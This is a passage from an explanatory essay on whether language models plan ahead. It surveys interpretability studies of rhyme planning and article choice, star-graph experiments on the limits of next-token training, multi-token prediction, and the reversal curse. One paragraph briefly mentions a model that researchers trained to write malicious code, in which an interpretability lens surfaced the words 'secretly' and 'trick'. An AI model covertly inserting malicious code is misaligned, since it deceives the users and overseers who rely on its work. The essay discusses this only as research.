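When a model writes "The cat is on the roof and won't come down", researchers can't tell from the text alone whether the network had computed anything about the ending by the time it reached "roof". They have to look at how training adjusts the network and what the network computes before each token is sampled.

### How a later token shapes earlier computation

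At each position in a text, a transformer builds an internal state, a long list of numbers that every layer updates, and then converts it into probabilities for the next token. Attention lets later positions use the states of earlier ones. If the state at "roof" encodes that the cat is stuck, the network can use that information to predict "down" four words later.

Training can strengthen this kind of preparation, because the loss on "down" depends partly on what the network computed at "roof". Write ℓⱼ for the loss at position j and θᵢ for the weights as the network uses them at position i. The weights are the same at every position, so the training algorithm adds up all their effects:

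gradient of the total loss = sum of ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ over all positions i and all j ≥ i

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at the position where the computation happens. The terms with j > i change that same computation to improve later predictions. Defenders of the simulator view are right that a network under teacher forcing can't make the coming text easier to predict, but it can still compute information in advance that helps predict that text.

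Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, asked how much language models plan ahead. In what they call pre-caching, a network computes something useless for the current prediction because it will help with later ones. In what they call breadcrumbs, the computation that best serves the current prediction also happens to help with later ones. To tell these apart, they trained "myopic" networks without the terms with j > i, so that training never adjusts the computation at position i to help predict the token at a later position j. A myopic network can still read its earlier states.

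They first built an artificial task that is easier with preparation. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number x and a switch. The right answer is x if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers if it is on. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a network this small. The task is much easier if each position computes the sine for its own number, which later positions can use but its own answer doesn't need. The table gives the loss divided by the share of positions where the switch is on. Always answering zero scores 1.26.

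| Switch is on | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The network learned to compute the sines in advance even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, which left a 90% chance that it would never need a given sine.

On ordinary English the effect was small. Wu and colleagues trained networks from scratch on 64-token passages, using GPT-2's 124-million-parameter design and no post-training. A version that could see only the current token had an average loss of 5.33. Myopic training reached 3.40 and ordinary training 3.28, so 94% of the benefit of context came without any deliberate preparation for later tokens. In base models of the Pythia family, the gap between myopic and ordinary training grew with model size, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The Pythia runs started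 from models that had already undergone ordinary training, so the myopic versions may have kept some preparation learned earlier.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

A network can look ahead even if the gap between ordinary and myopic training is small, because anticipating a later word can help it predict the current token. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" over "a", a network needs some information about the coming word, "accountant". Myopic training can therefore encourage this kind of anticipation too.

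Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. An internal representation of a later word must cause the model to write that word, which they call forward planning. The representation must also cause the model to write earlier words that suit the later one, which they call backward planning. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a network may already represent Austin at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop the network from writing "Austin". But the network would write "is" in any case, so this wouldn't count as backward planning.

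Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, all post-trained. The two smallest always chose "a". Only the largest was reliable, choosing "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it. To see how the models chose, they used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break down part of a model's computation into features, each ideally active for one concept. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the model had written the article. Switching such features off made the model less likely to write "an". Multiplying their activations by five where a model had failed made "an" more likely, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models.

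The "accountant" feature seems to raise the odds of "an" mostly through further steps rather than directly, because its effect was much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features. Models show the same pattern when they choose between "is" and "are" in "there is 1 dog left". Hanna and Ameisen use this to answer the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single unit, since a single unit is less plausible in the dog sentence.

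### A rhyme chosen at the line break

The best-known evidence for planning over a longer stretch comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a post-trained Anthropic model, as it completed a couplet. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit."

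The researchers built a replacement model with 30 million features that approximates Claude's computation, and used it to trace which features had contributed to "rabbit". Important features were active at the line break, before the second line had begun. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". This contradicted the expectation the researchers had set out to check, which was that the model would write most of the line before selecting an ending, then choose "rabbit" at the last moment because it rhymes and fits the carrot.

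They then changed these features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line, "His hunger was a powerful habit". The new line also dropped the word "like", which sets up a comparison that leads naturally to a rabbit but not to a habit. They traced "like" in the original line back to the "rabbit" features at the line break. In another test, they suppressed both candidates and inserted a feature for "green" from a different poem. They tried this at one token after another, and it affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

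To test how widely this worked, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it originally wrote a line ending in "peaceful night". With "green" inserted, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

The method has large gaps. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either their replacement model failed to capture planning in the others, or Claude doesn't always plan. Across all their work on Claude, the tracing gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose successful cases for the paper. The tracing also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it can't explain why information moves from one position to another. These problems make it hard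 to say how often Claude plans, but they matter less for whether it ever does, because the researchers carried out the interventions on Claude itself and not on the replacement model.

### What a probe can and can't show

Looking for plans takes less work with a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something from a model's internal states. A researcher might save the state at the end of each of a thousand prompts, let the model answer, and train a probe to predict the length of each answer from the saved state. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, count a model as planning its response if probes can predict attributes such as length before it has written anything.

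A probe may be able to predict features of a model's later output from its internal state even if the model has not planned that output. If some prompts ask for one word and others for an essay, a probe can predict the response's length by detecting which was requested. Hanna and Ameisen add the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers, but the model doesn't need a plan to write them. Even when a state contains information about a later word, the rest of the network may never use it.

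Activation patching tests whether a model uses an internal state by copying that state from one run into another and checking whether the output changes. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, applied both probing and activation patching to rhyming couplets. On general text, their probes predicted the token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did. In couplets, the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the line break, and probes at the line break predicted it far more accurately. This was true of the largest model they tested from each of three families, Gemma-3-27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B.

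The rhyme could be read from the state at the line break in all three models, but patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it there. When Ma and Rui replaced Gemma's state at the line break with the state from a poem with another rhyme, up to 63% of its lines took the other poem's rhyme. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 48% to 78%, because it rests on five pairs of prompts. In Qwen3-32B, which has no public base version, and in Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect at any layer. Those models kept using the state at the last word of the first line.

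### Other models, other results

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, looked for planning in 23 open base and instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's internal states at the end of lines with one rhyme, did the same for a second rhyme, and added 1.5 times the difference to the state at a single token. In most models, the next line then used the second rhyme about as often as it normally used the first. In one example, from an instruction-tuned model, a house built of brick had stood for years, "enduring every trick". After a shift towards rhymes in "-ain", the model preferred "enduring sun and rain".

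To test whether the middle of a line already led towards its rhyme, the researchers deleted the first line of the couplet and the last word of the second, then had the model supply that word again. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Instruction-tuned models generally scored higher than base models, but the base models' results show that next-token prediction alone can teach a model to write a line that leads towards its rhyme.

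However, the only position where the intervention worked in all the models was the last word of the first line, which the next line has to rhyme with. Changing the state there may be much like changing that word in the prompt, so the new ending is weak evidence of a plan. The changes in the middle of the line are better evidence. Maar and colleagues found a strong effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. It appeared in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions, so post-training doesn't seem to explain why these models behave more like Claude.

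Hanna and Ameisen found less planning in couplets than Maar and colleagues did. Their Qwen-3 models usually wrote most of the second line before features for "near the end of a line" became active. These features made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyme. Steering the larger models towards a new rhyme changed the ending about 40% of the time, but the new line led to the new rhyme no better than the original line did. The steering stayed on while the model completed both lines, which could have hidden a modest difference. Hanna and Ameisen did find a few signs of shorter plans, such as a feature for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night".

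Jacopin (2026) reports the clearest failure to reproduce the Claude result in *Planning or Improvisation?*, which tested four base models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin inserted the word "around" at the line break, Gemma 2 2B began the new line with it in 703 of 720 samples. The rhyme did not change, as in "Around the beach he soon found out." This kind of effect can't explain the Claude result, because there the inserted word came at the end of the line.

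Jacopin had selected features by the words they make more likely, which could miss a plan stored in another form. So he also replaced the network's entire state at the line break with the state from a poem that was identical except for the last word of the previous line. Only Gemma 2 2B rhymed well enough for this test. The other poem's rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that could easily be chance. The two states differed, so the network had recorded something about how the previous line ended, but it didn't use that record to choose the rhyme. Jacopin doesn't consider this a refutation of the Claude study, because the models he tested are much smaller.

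Size alone can't explain these results, since a 9-billion-parameter Gemma responds at the line break and a 70-billion-parameter Llama does not. A model that keeps attending to the first line may rhyme well without storing a plan at the break.

### Words the model never writes

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces a newer method, the "Jacobian lens", for finding words a model is disposed to produce now or later. Gurnee and colleagues measured how small changes in an internal state affect the odds of each token at that position and all later ones, averaged over a thousand prompts. The lens uses these measurements to turn a state into a ranked list of words. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, a post-trained model, to count to five and introspect, the list included "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor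 the answer.

These words are hard to reconcile with the idea that a network computes only the next token, and keeping track of progress is part of carrying out most plans. But a word's appearance on the list doesn't mean the model plans to write it, as "halfway" shows. The lens measures what a state would tend to make the model write across many contexts, which may have little to do with what the model is about to write in this one.

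Interventions strengthen the evidence here too. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the representations the lens picks out, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. This shows that the model uses these representations, but not that it uses them to plan.

In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens showed "secretly" and "trick". These words look more like an intention, but a model that merely recognised a trick in someone else's code might produce them too. Researchers also compared a base model with its post-trained version. After post-training, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in the list while the model was still reading the user's message, so post-training seems to affect what the assistant is ready to say well before it starts writing.

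### From a planned word to a goal

The rhyming results refute the claim that language models compute nothing beyond the next token. They are also a problem for the pachinko view's premise that no step between the prompt and the token compares possible outcomes with something the system wants. Claude had two possible endings active at the line break and wrote towards one of them. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", it wrote a different line that ended in another rhyme.

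The model resembles a poet planning a rhyme only up to a point. When researchers inserted "green" after a line ending in "light", the model wrote a line leading to "green", which doesn't rhyme. A poet who wanted the couplet to rhyme would have tried to restore the rhyme. But the insertion may have replaced the model's aim, so that it pursued the new one. We can't tell from the experiment which description is better.

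The plan covers one line. The need for a rhyme came from the prompt, and the same model wouldn't need "rabbit" or "habit" to write a shopping list. A supporter of the simulator view can say that the plan belongs to the poet the model is portraying. These experiments don't show an aim that lasts beyond the poem, let alone one that an agent keeps for hours.

Training may affect how far ahead models plan. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is still given the correct "an" when it predicts the next word. Other researchers have built tasks on which this kind of training fails to teach planning at all. A model trained by reinforcement learning on its own outputs has to continue from its own "a", so planning may help it more. The higher planning scores of instruction-tuned models fit this suggestion,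 but instruction tuning often also includes imitation of chosen answers, so comparing those models with their base versions can't show whether reinforcement learning caused the difference.

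## Where training on the next token fails to teach planning

A critic can accept that some large models choose a rhyme before writing the line and still doubt that next-token training is a good way to produce planners. One objection is that when a model writes by building on its own output, it will sooner or later make a mistake, and its mistakes accumulate. The other is that during training on some tasks, a model can lower its loss so easily without planning that it never learns to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue for the second objection in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*.

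### Errors that accumulate

People often associate the argument about writing with the computer scientist Yann LeCun. Suppose each step of an answer has a probability e of being wrong, the steps are independent, and one wrong step ruins the answer. The probability that all n steps are right is then (1 − e)ⁿ. The table uses an error rate of 1% per step, first with no errors fixed and then with the model fixing nine in ten.

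| Steps | Chance of success, no repairs | Chance of success, nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | about 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.00005 |

Repairing errors at a fixed rate keeps the model reliable for about ten times as many steps, but its success rate still falls towards zero as tasks get longer, which supports the critics.

The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose a model misunderstands one problem in ten, gets 10% of the steps wrong on those problems, and makes no mistakes on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it correctly completes 90% of 1,000-step problems. The formula also assumes that only one answer is right. That may be true of a long multiplication, but an essay can be good despite many odd word choices.

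The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on whether real errors are independent and go uncorrected. Teacher forcing may leave a model poor at correcting its errors, because it gives the model no practice at recovering from them. Reinforcement learning provides that practice, and even without it, the base model Qwen2.5-7B caught one of its own mistakes and tried again.

Bachmann and Nagarajan object instead that a model trained on next-token prediction may never learn which step is right. Software that checks the model's steps and goes back after an error can't fix that. It might be enough to get a good plan out of a model that is right 99% of the time at each step, because that model has already learned nearly everything about the task.

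### The star graph

To show that this can happen, they designed a route-finding task on a star-shaped graph, in which several arms, each an unbranched chain of nodes, extend from a central start node. The model receives all the connections in random order, along with the start node and the node at the end of one arm, and has to write the path between those two nodes.

For example, suppose one arm runs 5 → 12 → 8 → 31 and the other runs 5 → 40 → 3 → 17. The model receives the connections as a shuffled list: 40 → 3, 8 → 31, 5 → 40, 12 → 8, 3 → 17, 5 → 12. If the path must end at 31, the model should write 5, 12, 8, 31. A person can solve this by working backwards from 31. Only 8 leads to 31, only 12 leads to 8, and 5, the start, leads to 12.

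Teacher forcing gives the model an easier way to predict most of the path. When the model predicts the node after 12, it can already see the 12, so it only needs to find the connection that starts there and copy the other end. It can do the same after 8. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer's involuntary cues. This doesn't work for predicting 12 itself, because two connections leave the start node.

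They trained two small networks from scratch, a transformer and a Mamba network, which has a different design. They also further trained GPT-2 large, a base model, on the graphs with the same next-token loss. None of the models had any other post-training. Each training set had 200,000 graphs, and the test graphs had the same shape but new random numbers as labels.

The table gives the percentage of new graphs that GPT-2 large solved after ordinary training and after two remedies. Path lengths include the start node.

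| Graph | Guessing an arm | Ordinary training | Path written backwards | Whole path predicted at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
| 5 arms, 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms, 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 arms, 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

On graphs with d arms, models trained in the ordinary way succeeded about 1 time in d. To check that the models had learned to copy, Bachmann and Nagarajan inserted a random neighbour of the start node as the first step. On graphs with up to ten arms, all three models followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, even when it was the wrong arm. When the small transformer got the correct first step, it could nearly always complete even a path of 40 nodes. Accumulating errors therefore can't explain the failure, because the model goes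 wrong at the first step and makes almost no mistakes after it.

At the start node, these models choose each arm with roughly equal probability, and that choice determines the rest of the path, as the pachinko image describes.

### Why the first step remains a guess

Once a model has learned to copy, its loss on the later nodes is close to zero, but with five arms its loss on the first node is still log 5, or 1.61. Nearly all the loss that training could still remove therefore depends on finding the right arm, whereas solving the murder in a detective novel barely changes the average loss. Even so, the model doesn't learn to find the right arm, so a strong incentive to plan doesn't guarantee that training will produce planning.

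Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that this is because a partly correct solution doesn't lower the loss. To find the first node, the network has to chain several look-ups, and one wrong look-up leads to an unrelated part of the graph. With ten candidate rules for each of four look-ups, there would be 10,000 combinations to search, and only the correct one would lower the loss. They acknowledge that the search would be much shorter for a network biased toward using the same rule at every step.

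In principle, the loss on the later nodes could help the model learn to find the first one, just as the loss on later tokens led the networks of Wu and colleagues to compute sines in advance. But once the model can copy the later nodes, the loss on them is near zero and barely changes the weights, so it no longer helps the model learn to find the first node.

A further test supports this explanation. GPT-2 large still did no better than chance when it was trained to predict only the first node, with no later nodes to copy. So the first step is hard to learn by itself, and copying removes the training signal that might have made it easier.

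Both remedies restore that signal. If the model writes the path backwards, it can find each node with a single look-up. Token order also affects which facts a model can recall, a problem called the reversal curse, but this task doesn't depend on recall because all the information is in the prompt.

The other remedy, teacherless training, replaces the correct path in the model's input with blank tokens. The model can no longer copy from the previous node and has to predict the whole path from the graph. On graphs with five arms, GPT-2 large became accurate on the later nodes before the earlier ones, as if it were working backwards from the end. But Mamba never learned the task this way, and the small transformer learned only the easiest graph. Teacherless training also helped a small transformer learn three-digit addition from fewer examples, though writing the digits of the answer in reverse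 order helped more.

### Practice on easier graphs

Frydenlund (2025) showed in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* that small changes make the task learnable, mostly without giving up teacher forcing. The experiments used small eight-layer transformers trained from scratch.

In one version, the prompt could name any node on the arm, not just the last. If it names the first node after the start, the model only has to repeat it. If it names the second, one look-up is enough, and harder cases build on these. Mixing graphs of different lengths also worked, as did replacing some of the correct nodes in the model's input with random ones. Since several of these versions still allow copying, Frydenlund concludes that the task was unlearnable because the models lacked practice on parts of the problem, not because they could copy.

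Another experiment gives reason to doubt that the task tests planning at all. Before writing the path, the models had to list the first and last nodes of each arm as a pair, which requires following every arm but not choosing between them. The models learned which nodes were first and which were last, but usually couldn't match them, and they solved the task in only 4 of 80 runs. Frydenlund infers that the difficulty lies in reconstructing an arm, not in planning. That distinction seems too sharp, because working out where each option leads is a large part of planning.

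None of these fixes worked reliably as the graphs grew, even though the largest graphs had only five arms or paths of 15 nodes. The results also depend heavily on the set-up. Naming any node on the arm worked well with a constant supply of new graphs, but it worked in only 3 of 20 runs with settings like those of the original study. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024), an earlier paper by Frydenlund, points out that teacherless training is also unreliable.

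### Putting the future into the training text

In *Looking beyond the next token*, Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues (2025) kept the next-token loss and changed only the training text. Their method, TRELAWNEY, copies a later part of a text to an earlier point and puts special markers around the copy. In our example, the model would see 5, then 8 between markers, then 12, 8, 31. They changed about half of the training examples this way and never included the first step in the copy.

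They trained Llama-3.2-1B, a base model, on 200,000 star graphs. Trained on unchanged text, it did no better than chance. Trained with TRELAWNEY, it solved every test graph with five-node paths and 2, 5 or 20 arms, even when it wrote the path directly. On graphs with two arms and ten-node paths, it still did no better than chance when it wrote the path directly, but it solved 91% when it wrote some later nodes first. Next-token training can therefore teach the first step if the information in the text is in a helpful order.

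Ordinary next-token training on the unchanged graphs taught a larger base model, Llama-3.2-3B, to solve every test graph with five-node paths and two or five arms. It still performed at chance on graphs with 20 arms or ten-node paths. Thankaraj and colleagues speculate that larger models do more computation in advance. Whatever the reason, next-token training doesn't always produce the original failure.

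TRELAWNEY also helped Llama-3.2-1B trace an algorithm for finding groups of nodes that can all reach one another. On the largest problems tested, accuracy rose from 27% to 48%, and to 51% when the model first wrote its own prediction of a later step.

The results on children's stories were mixed. When Thankaraj and colleagues specified a sentence for the story to reach, GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the TRELAWNEY model's stories to those of an ordinary model prompted with examples 77% of the time. When neither model was given a goal, that figure fell to 40%. The training made the model better at reaching an ending that someone else supplied, but there is no sign that it helped the model plan its own stories.

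### Predicting several tokens at once

Multi-token prediction changes the training objective but keeps the same text. During training, the network has extra outputs that predict the token after next, the one after that, and so on. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers directly on the test tasks, with no post-training. They used only the ordinary next-token output when testing the models, so any benefit had to come from training.

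On star graphs with two arms and five-node paths, adding one extra output raised accuracy from 50% to 100% with 500,000 training examples. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% no matter how much data the model had.

They then tried a binary tree, in which every node on the way to the end has two branches, so the model can't just copy the next node. Ordinary training now improved with more data, which suggests that it can teach some planning when this shortcut is missing. Multi-token prediction still did better in most settings, so it does more than block the shortcut.

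It also helped on two puzzles, Countdown and 3-SAT. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it chooses "true" or "false" for each variable so that a set of logical conditions all hold.

| Task | Next token only | Two tokens | Seven tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 60.3% | 60.4% | 64.9% |
| 3-SAT | 10.4% | 28.2% | 87.5% |

The improvement on 3-SAT is very large, while the one on Countdown is modest, so the benefit depends a great deal on the task.

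Huang and colleagues explain the benefit mathematically for a simplified two-layer transformer and a graph with two arms, each with one node between the start and the end. The model has to write the middle node first, while its extra output has to predict the end, which is always in the same position in the prompt. Training to lower the loss on that extra output teaches the first layer to attend to that position. The second layer can then search the list of connections for the one that leads to the end and read off the node before it, so the network learns to reason backwards from the goal.

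With next-token training alone, the first layer gets its training signal through an untrained second layer that averages over all positions. The correct middle node appears somewhere in the list, but never at the position where the prompt names the end. Training therefore pushes the first layer's attention away from the position it needs to attend to, and the network doesn't learn the solution even though it can represent it.

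The proof fixes some parts of the network by hand and treats the two layers as learning one after the other. Still, a standard eight-layer transformer trained on larger star graphs showed similar attention patterns. Developers use multi-token prediction in some large models, including DeepSeek-V3, so even the first stage of training isn't always purely next-token prediction.

### Riddles that need their answer first

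A star-graph problem has one right answer, and writing that answer backwards makes the problem easy. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks with many right answers, including some tasks that can't be made easier by writing the answer in a different order. The paper compares one of the tasks to inventing the riddle "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The answer comes last, but the riddle's writer has to think of it before choosing shoes and spies.

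In one version of this task, a hidden graph has five parents with 500 children each. The model trains on triples, each made of two children followed by the parent they share, and has to produce new ones. The efficient way is to choose the parent first and then two of its children, which requires learning only the 5 × 500 = 2,500 links between parents and children.

Under teacher forcing, the parent is easy to predict because both children are already in the model's input, so training does little to make the model choose a parent in advance. The model then has to learn which children can follow which others, and there are 5 × 500², or 1.25 million, such pairs. The training set had 50,000 examples, which is plenty for the efficient method but far too few to cover the pairs.

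Nagarajan and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a pretrained model, on this task and three others. They scored it by the share of its outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. Adding teacherless training to the next-token loss raised the score nearly fivefold on this task and on a similar one, finding triangles in a graph. Much of the difference arose because the model trained only on the next-token loss repeated training examples more often. Smaller transformers gained much less, or nothing.

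This failure is weaker than the one on the star graph. The models with ordinary training did learn something, and Nagarajan and colleagues expect the gap to shrink with more training data. They describe the problem as inefficient use of data, not an inability to learn.

Nagarajan and colleagues also moved the randomness from the output to the input. They put a string of ten random letters before each training example, then gave the trained model new strings and always took its most probable next token. The outputs still varied, and many were valid and new. With Gemma, this worked as well as or better than drawing tokens at random. The only random draw comes before the model writes anything, which may let it choose one idea and follow it throughout. The researchers say they don't yet understand why meaningless letters work so well.

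### From constructed graphs to ordinary text

These experiments count against the argument that a model must learn to plan because planning would lower its loss. On the star graph, planning would remove nearly all the remaining loss, but ordinary training usually didn't teach it. The experiments don't show that next-token training can't teach planning, because some of Frydenlund's models and Llama-3.2-3B learned small star graphs with teacher forcing, and base models outside these experiments write lines that lead towards a rhyme.

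Ordinary text also differs from the star graph in ways that probably help. It includes problems of many sizes, so a model can practise on short plans before longer ones. Much of it presents a result before the steps that led there, as an accident report does, or lists intermediate goals, as an outline does. These features resemble those of Frydenlund's easier graphs and TRELAWNEY's rearranged text. Later parts of ordinary text are also rarely as predictable as the later nodes on an arm, so the loss on them can keep training the earlier computation.

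Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that the problem carries over to fiction. In their example, a hero's friend turns against him and later turns out to have been a double agent. A writer has to plan the secret before writing the betrayal, but a model that has already read the betrayal can predict the explanation fairly easily. They conjecture that a model trained on such stories would write arbitrary twists and then improvise reasons for them. They didn't test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text or to very large models.

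The inefficient use of data seems more likely to carry over to large models than the complete failure on star graphs. A large model may have seen enough examples to learn common kinds of plan despite the shortcuts, but not enough to learn plans that are long, rare and rarely explained in its training data. Nobody has tested this by training two otherwise identical frontier models with different objectives, and the largest model in the experiments above had 3 billion parameters.

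Models that write a chain of thought can also avoid the problem by writing the path backwards in their reasoning and then copying it out in the right order. This turns the star-graph task into the version that GPT-2 large solved almost perfectly. Reinforcement learning could encourage this habit, but it might not help much without written reasoning, because a reward for reaching the right end would indicate little more than whether the model's first step was correct, and training on that step alone wasn't enough.

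The star-graph task tests only part of goal-directed reasoning. A model that solves it has chosen a step because of where it leads, even if the user picked the destination. But only one route leads to each end, so the task can't show whether the model would look for another route if the first were blocked.

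## Whether facts learned separately can be combined

On the star graph, the prompt contains every connection the model needs, but people pursuing a goal usually have to combine things they learned on different occasions. Someone whose last train is cancelled may remember hearing at Christmas that a cousin works near the station, and hearing in a phone call that she drives home at six. They can then work out that the cousin could give them a lift, though nobody told them so. A language model has read about many more subjects than any person, but this knowledge will rarely help it get around an obstacle if the model can use each fact only in the form in which it learned it.

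### Knowing a fact in one direction

Models often fail to recall even a single fact when a question reverses the order in which they learned it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 base models on invented facts, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always had the name first and others always had the description first, and each appeared in 30 paraphrases. The table gives the percentage of questions that the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, answered correctly.

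| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |

The 50% figure is partly due to the marking, since a description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. In the last column, the models not only scored zero but, when shown the description of someone whose name had always come first, gave the right name no more probability than a random name from the training data. Berglund and colleagues also tried other model sizes, Llama models, a larger dataset, and extra facts shown in both orders so that the models could learn that such facts are reversible, but none of these changes helped.

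GPT-4 can infer "B is A" when the prompt contains "A is B", so the models aren't simply bad at logic. But training a model on "A is B" doesn't make it learn "B is A" as well.

Something similar seems to happen with real facts. GPT-4, a post-trained model, could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time. Given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though the researchers asked ten times and counted one right answer as a success. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name Tom Cruise as her son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid giving out information about private individuals, which would lower the second figure. However, Llama-1 base models, which have had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

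These results support part of the pachinko view. Training on a sentence seems to have taught the model to recall the fact in the order it was stated, but not in reverse. People have a milder form of this problem. They find it hard to recite the alphabet backwards, but a person who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can normally say who the first woman in space was.

### Why the order of prediction matters

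Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trace the problem to the training objective. The chain rule lets us split the probability of a two-token text in either order:

p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) = p(x₂) × p(x₁ | x₂)

The joint probability of x₁ and x₂ can be factored as p(x₁)p(x₂ | x₁) or as p(x₂)p(x₁ | x₂). The two are equal for any true distribution, but next-token training adjusts the network's outputs only for the first. A network can therefore get p(x₂ | x₁) exactly right and still produce nonsense when someone asks it for p(x₁ | x₂).

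In principle, a model that can predict a film's title from its director's name has enough information to work out the director from the title. Suppose a model knows 1,000 equally likely directors. It gives "A Journey Through Time" a probability of 0.9 after Daphne Barrington's name and 0.0001 after each of the others. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Barrington directed the film is 0.9 / (0.9 + 999 × 0.0001), or about 0.90. But to get this answer, the network would have to compute the title's probability after each of the 1,000 names, which predicting text in the forward direction never requires.

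If this explanation is right, a different objective should remove the problem. Kitouni and colleagues compared next-token training with masked training, which hides a random share of the tokens and has the model fill them in from the rest. They used small models trained only for these tests. The three tasks used arbitrary pairs of codes, the names and birth dates of 10,000 invented people, and facts from Wikipedia passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

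| Task | Next token, forward | Next token, backward | Random masking, forward | Random masking, backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of codes | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Names and birth dates | 100 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| Wikipedia facts | 14 | 4.3 | 11 | 7.9 |

The first two rows fit the explanation very well. The gain on Wikipedia is small, and random masking did slightly worse forward there, probably because random masking is a much harder task to learn. Mistral 7B, a much larger pretrained model, scored 21% forward and about 5% backward after further next-token training on the same passages, and its backward score was about the same before that training. Random masking also solved the star-graph task, so the two failures may share a cause.

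The results also depend on the details of the objective. A model trained with the same share of tokens hidden every time scored only 21% forward and 22% backward on the pairs of codes. One reason is that a long name may never be hidden in full, so the model always sees part of the answer. Adding copies of the text with the tokens in reverse order didn't help either, since a model trained on "Barrington Daphne" still hasn't been trained to write "Daphne Barrington" after the film's title.

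Reversing the text while keeping each name intact does work. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, proposed training on every text in both directions this way. But if nothing marks the reversed copies, a model can learn from "Alice likes Bob" that Bob likes Alice. In one of Kitouni and colleagues' tests, a model made this kind of mistake 44% of the time when trained without markers and never when trained with them.

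A model trained to answer reversed questions may still not have learned a single fact that it can use in both directions. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested two forms of masked training on invented celebrities like those of Berglund and colleagues. BERT-Large, an older pretrained model that reads in both directions, answered 86% of the reversed questions correctly, and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 4B answered 45%. Both scores fell to zero when the training never required the models to fill in the name that the reversed question asks for.

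Coda-Forno and colleagues also compared the models' internal states for a fact and its reverse. The states were far apart, and a linear classifier couldn't distinguish the shift between a fact and its reverse from the shift between that fact and certain other facts. This suggests the models had stored two separate facts, though there could be a more complicated link that a linear classifier would miss.

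The reversal curse may hardly matter for well-known facts, because people write them in both orders. However, Golovneva and colleagues point out that most things are mentioned rarely, so the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of training text. The facts a model can use in only one direction will tend to be obscure, and an original idea is more likely to depend on an obscure fact than a famous one.

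### Where was Russ's spouse born?

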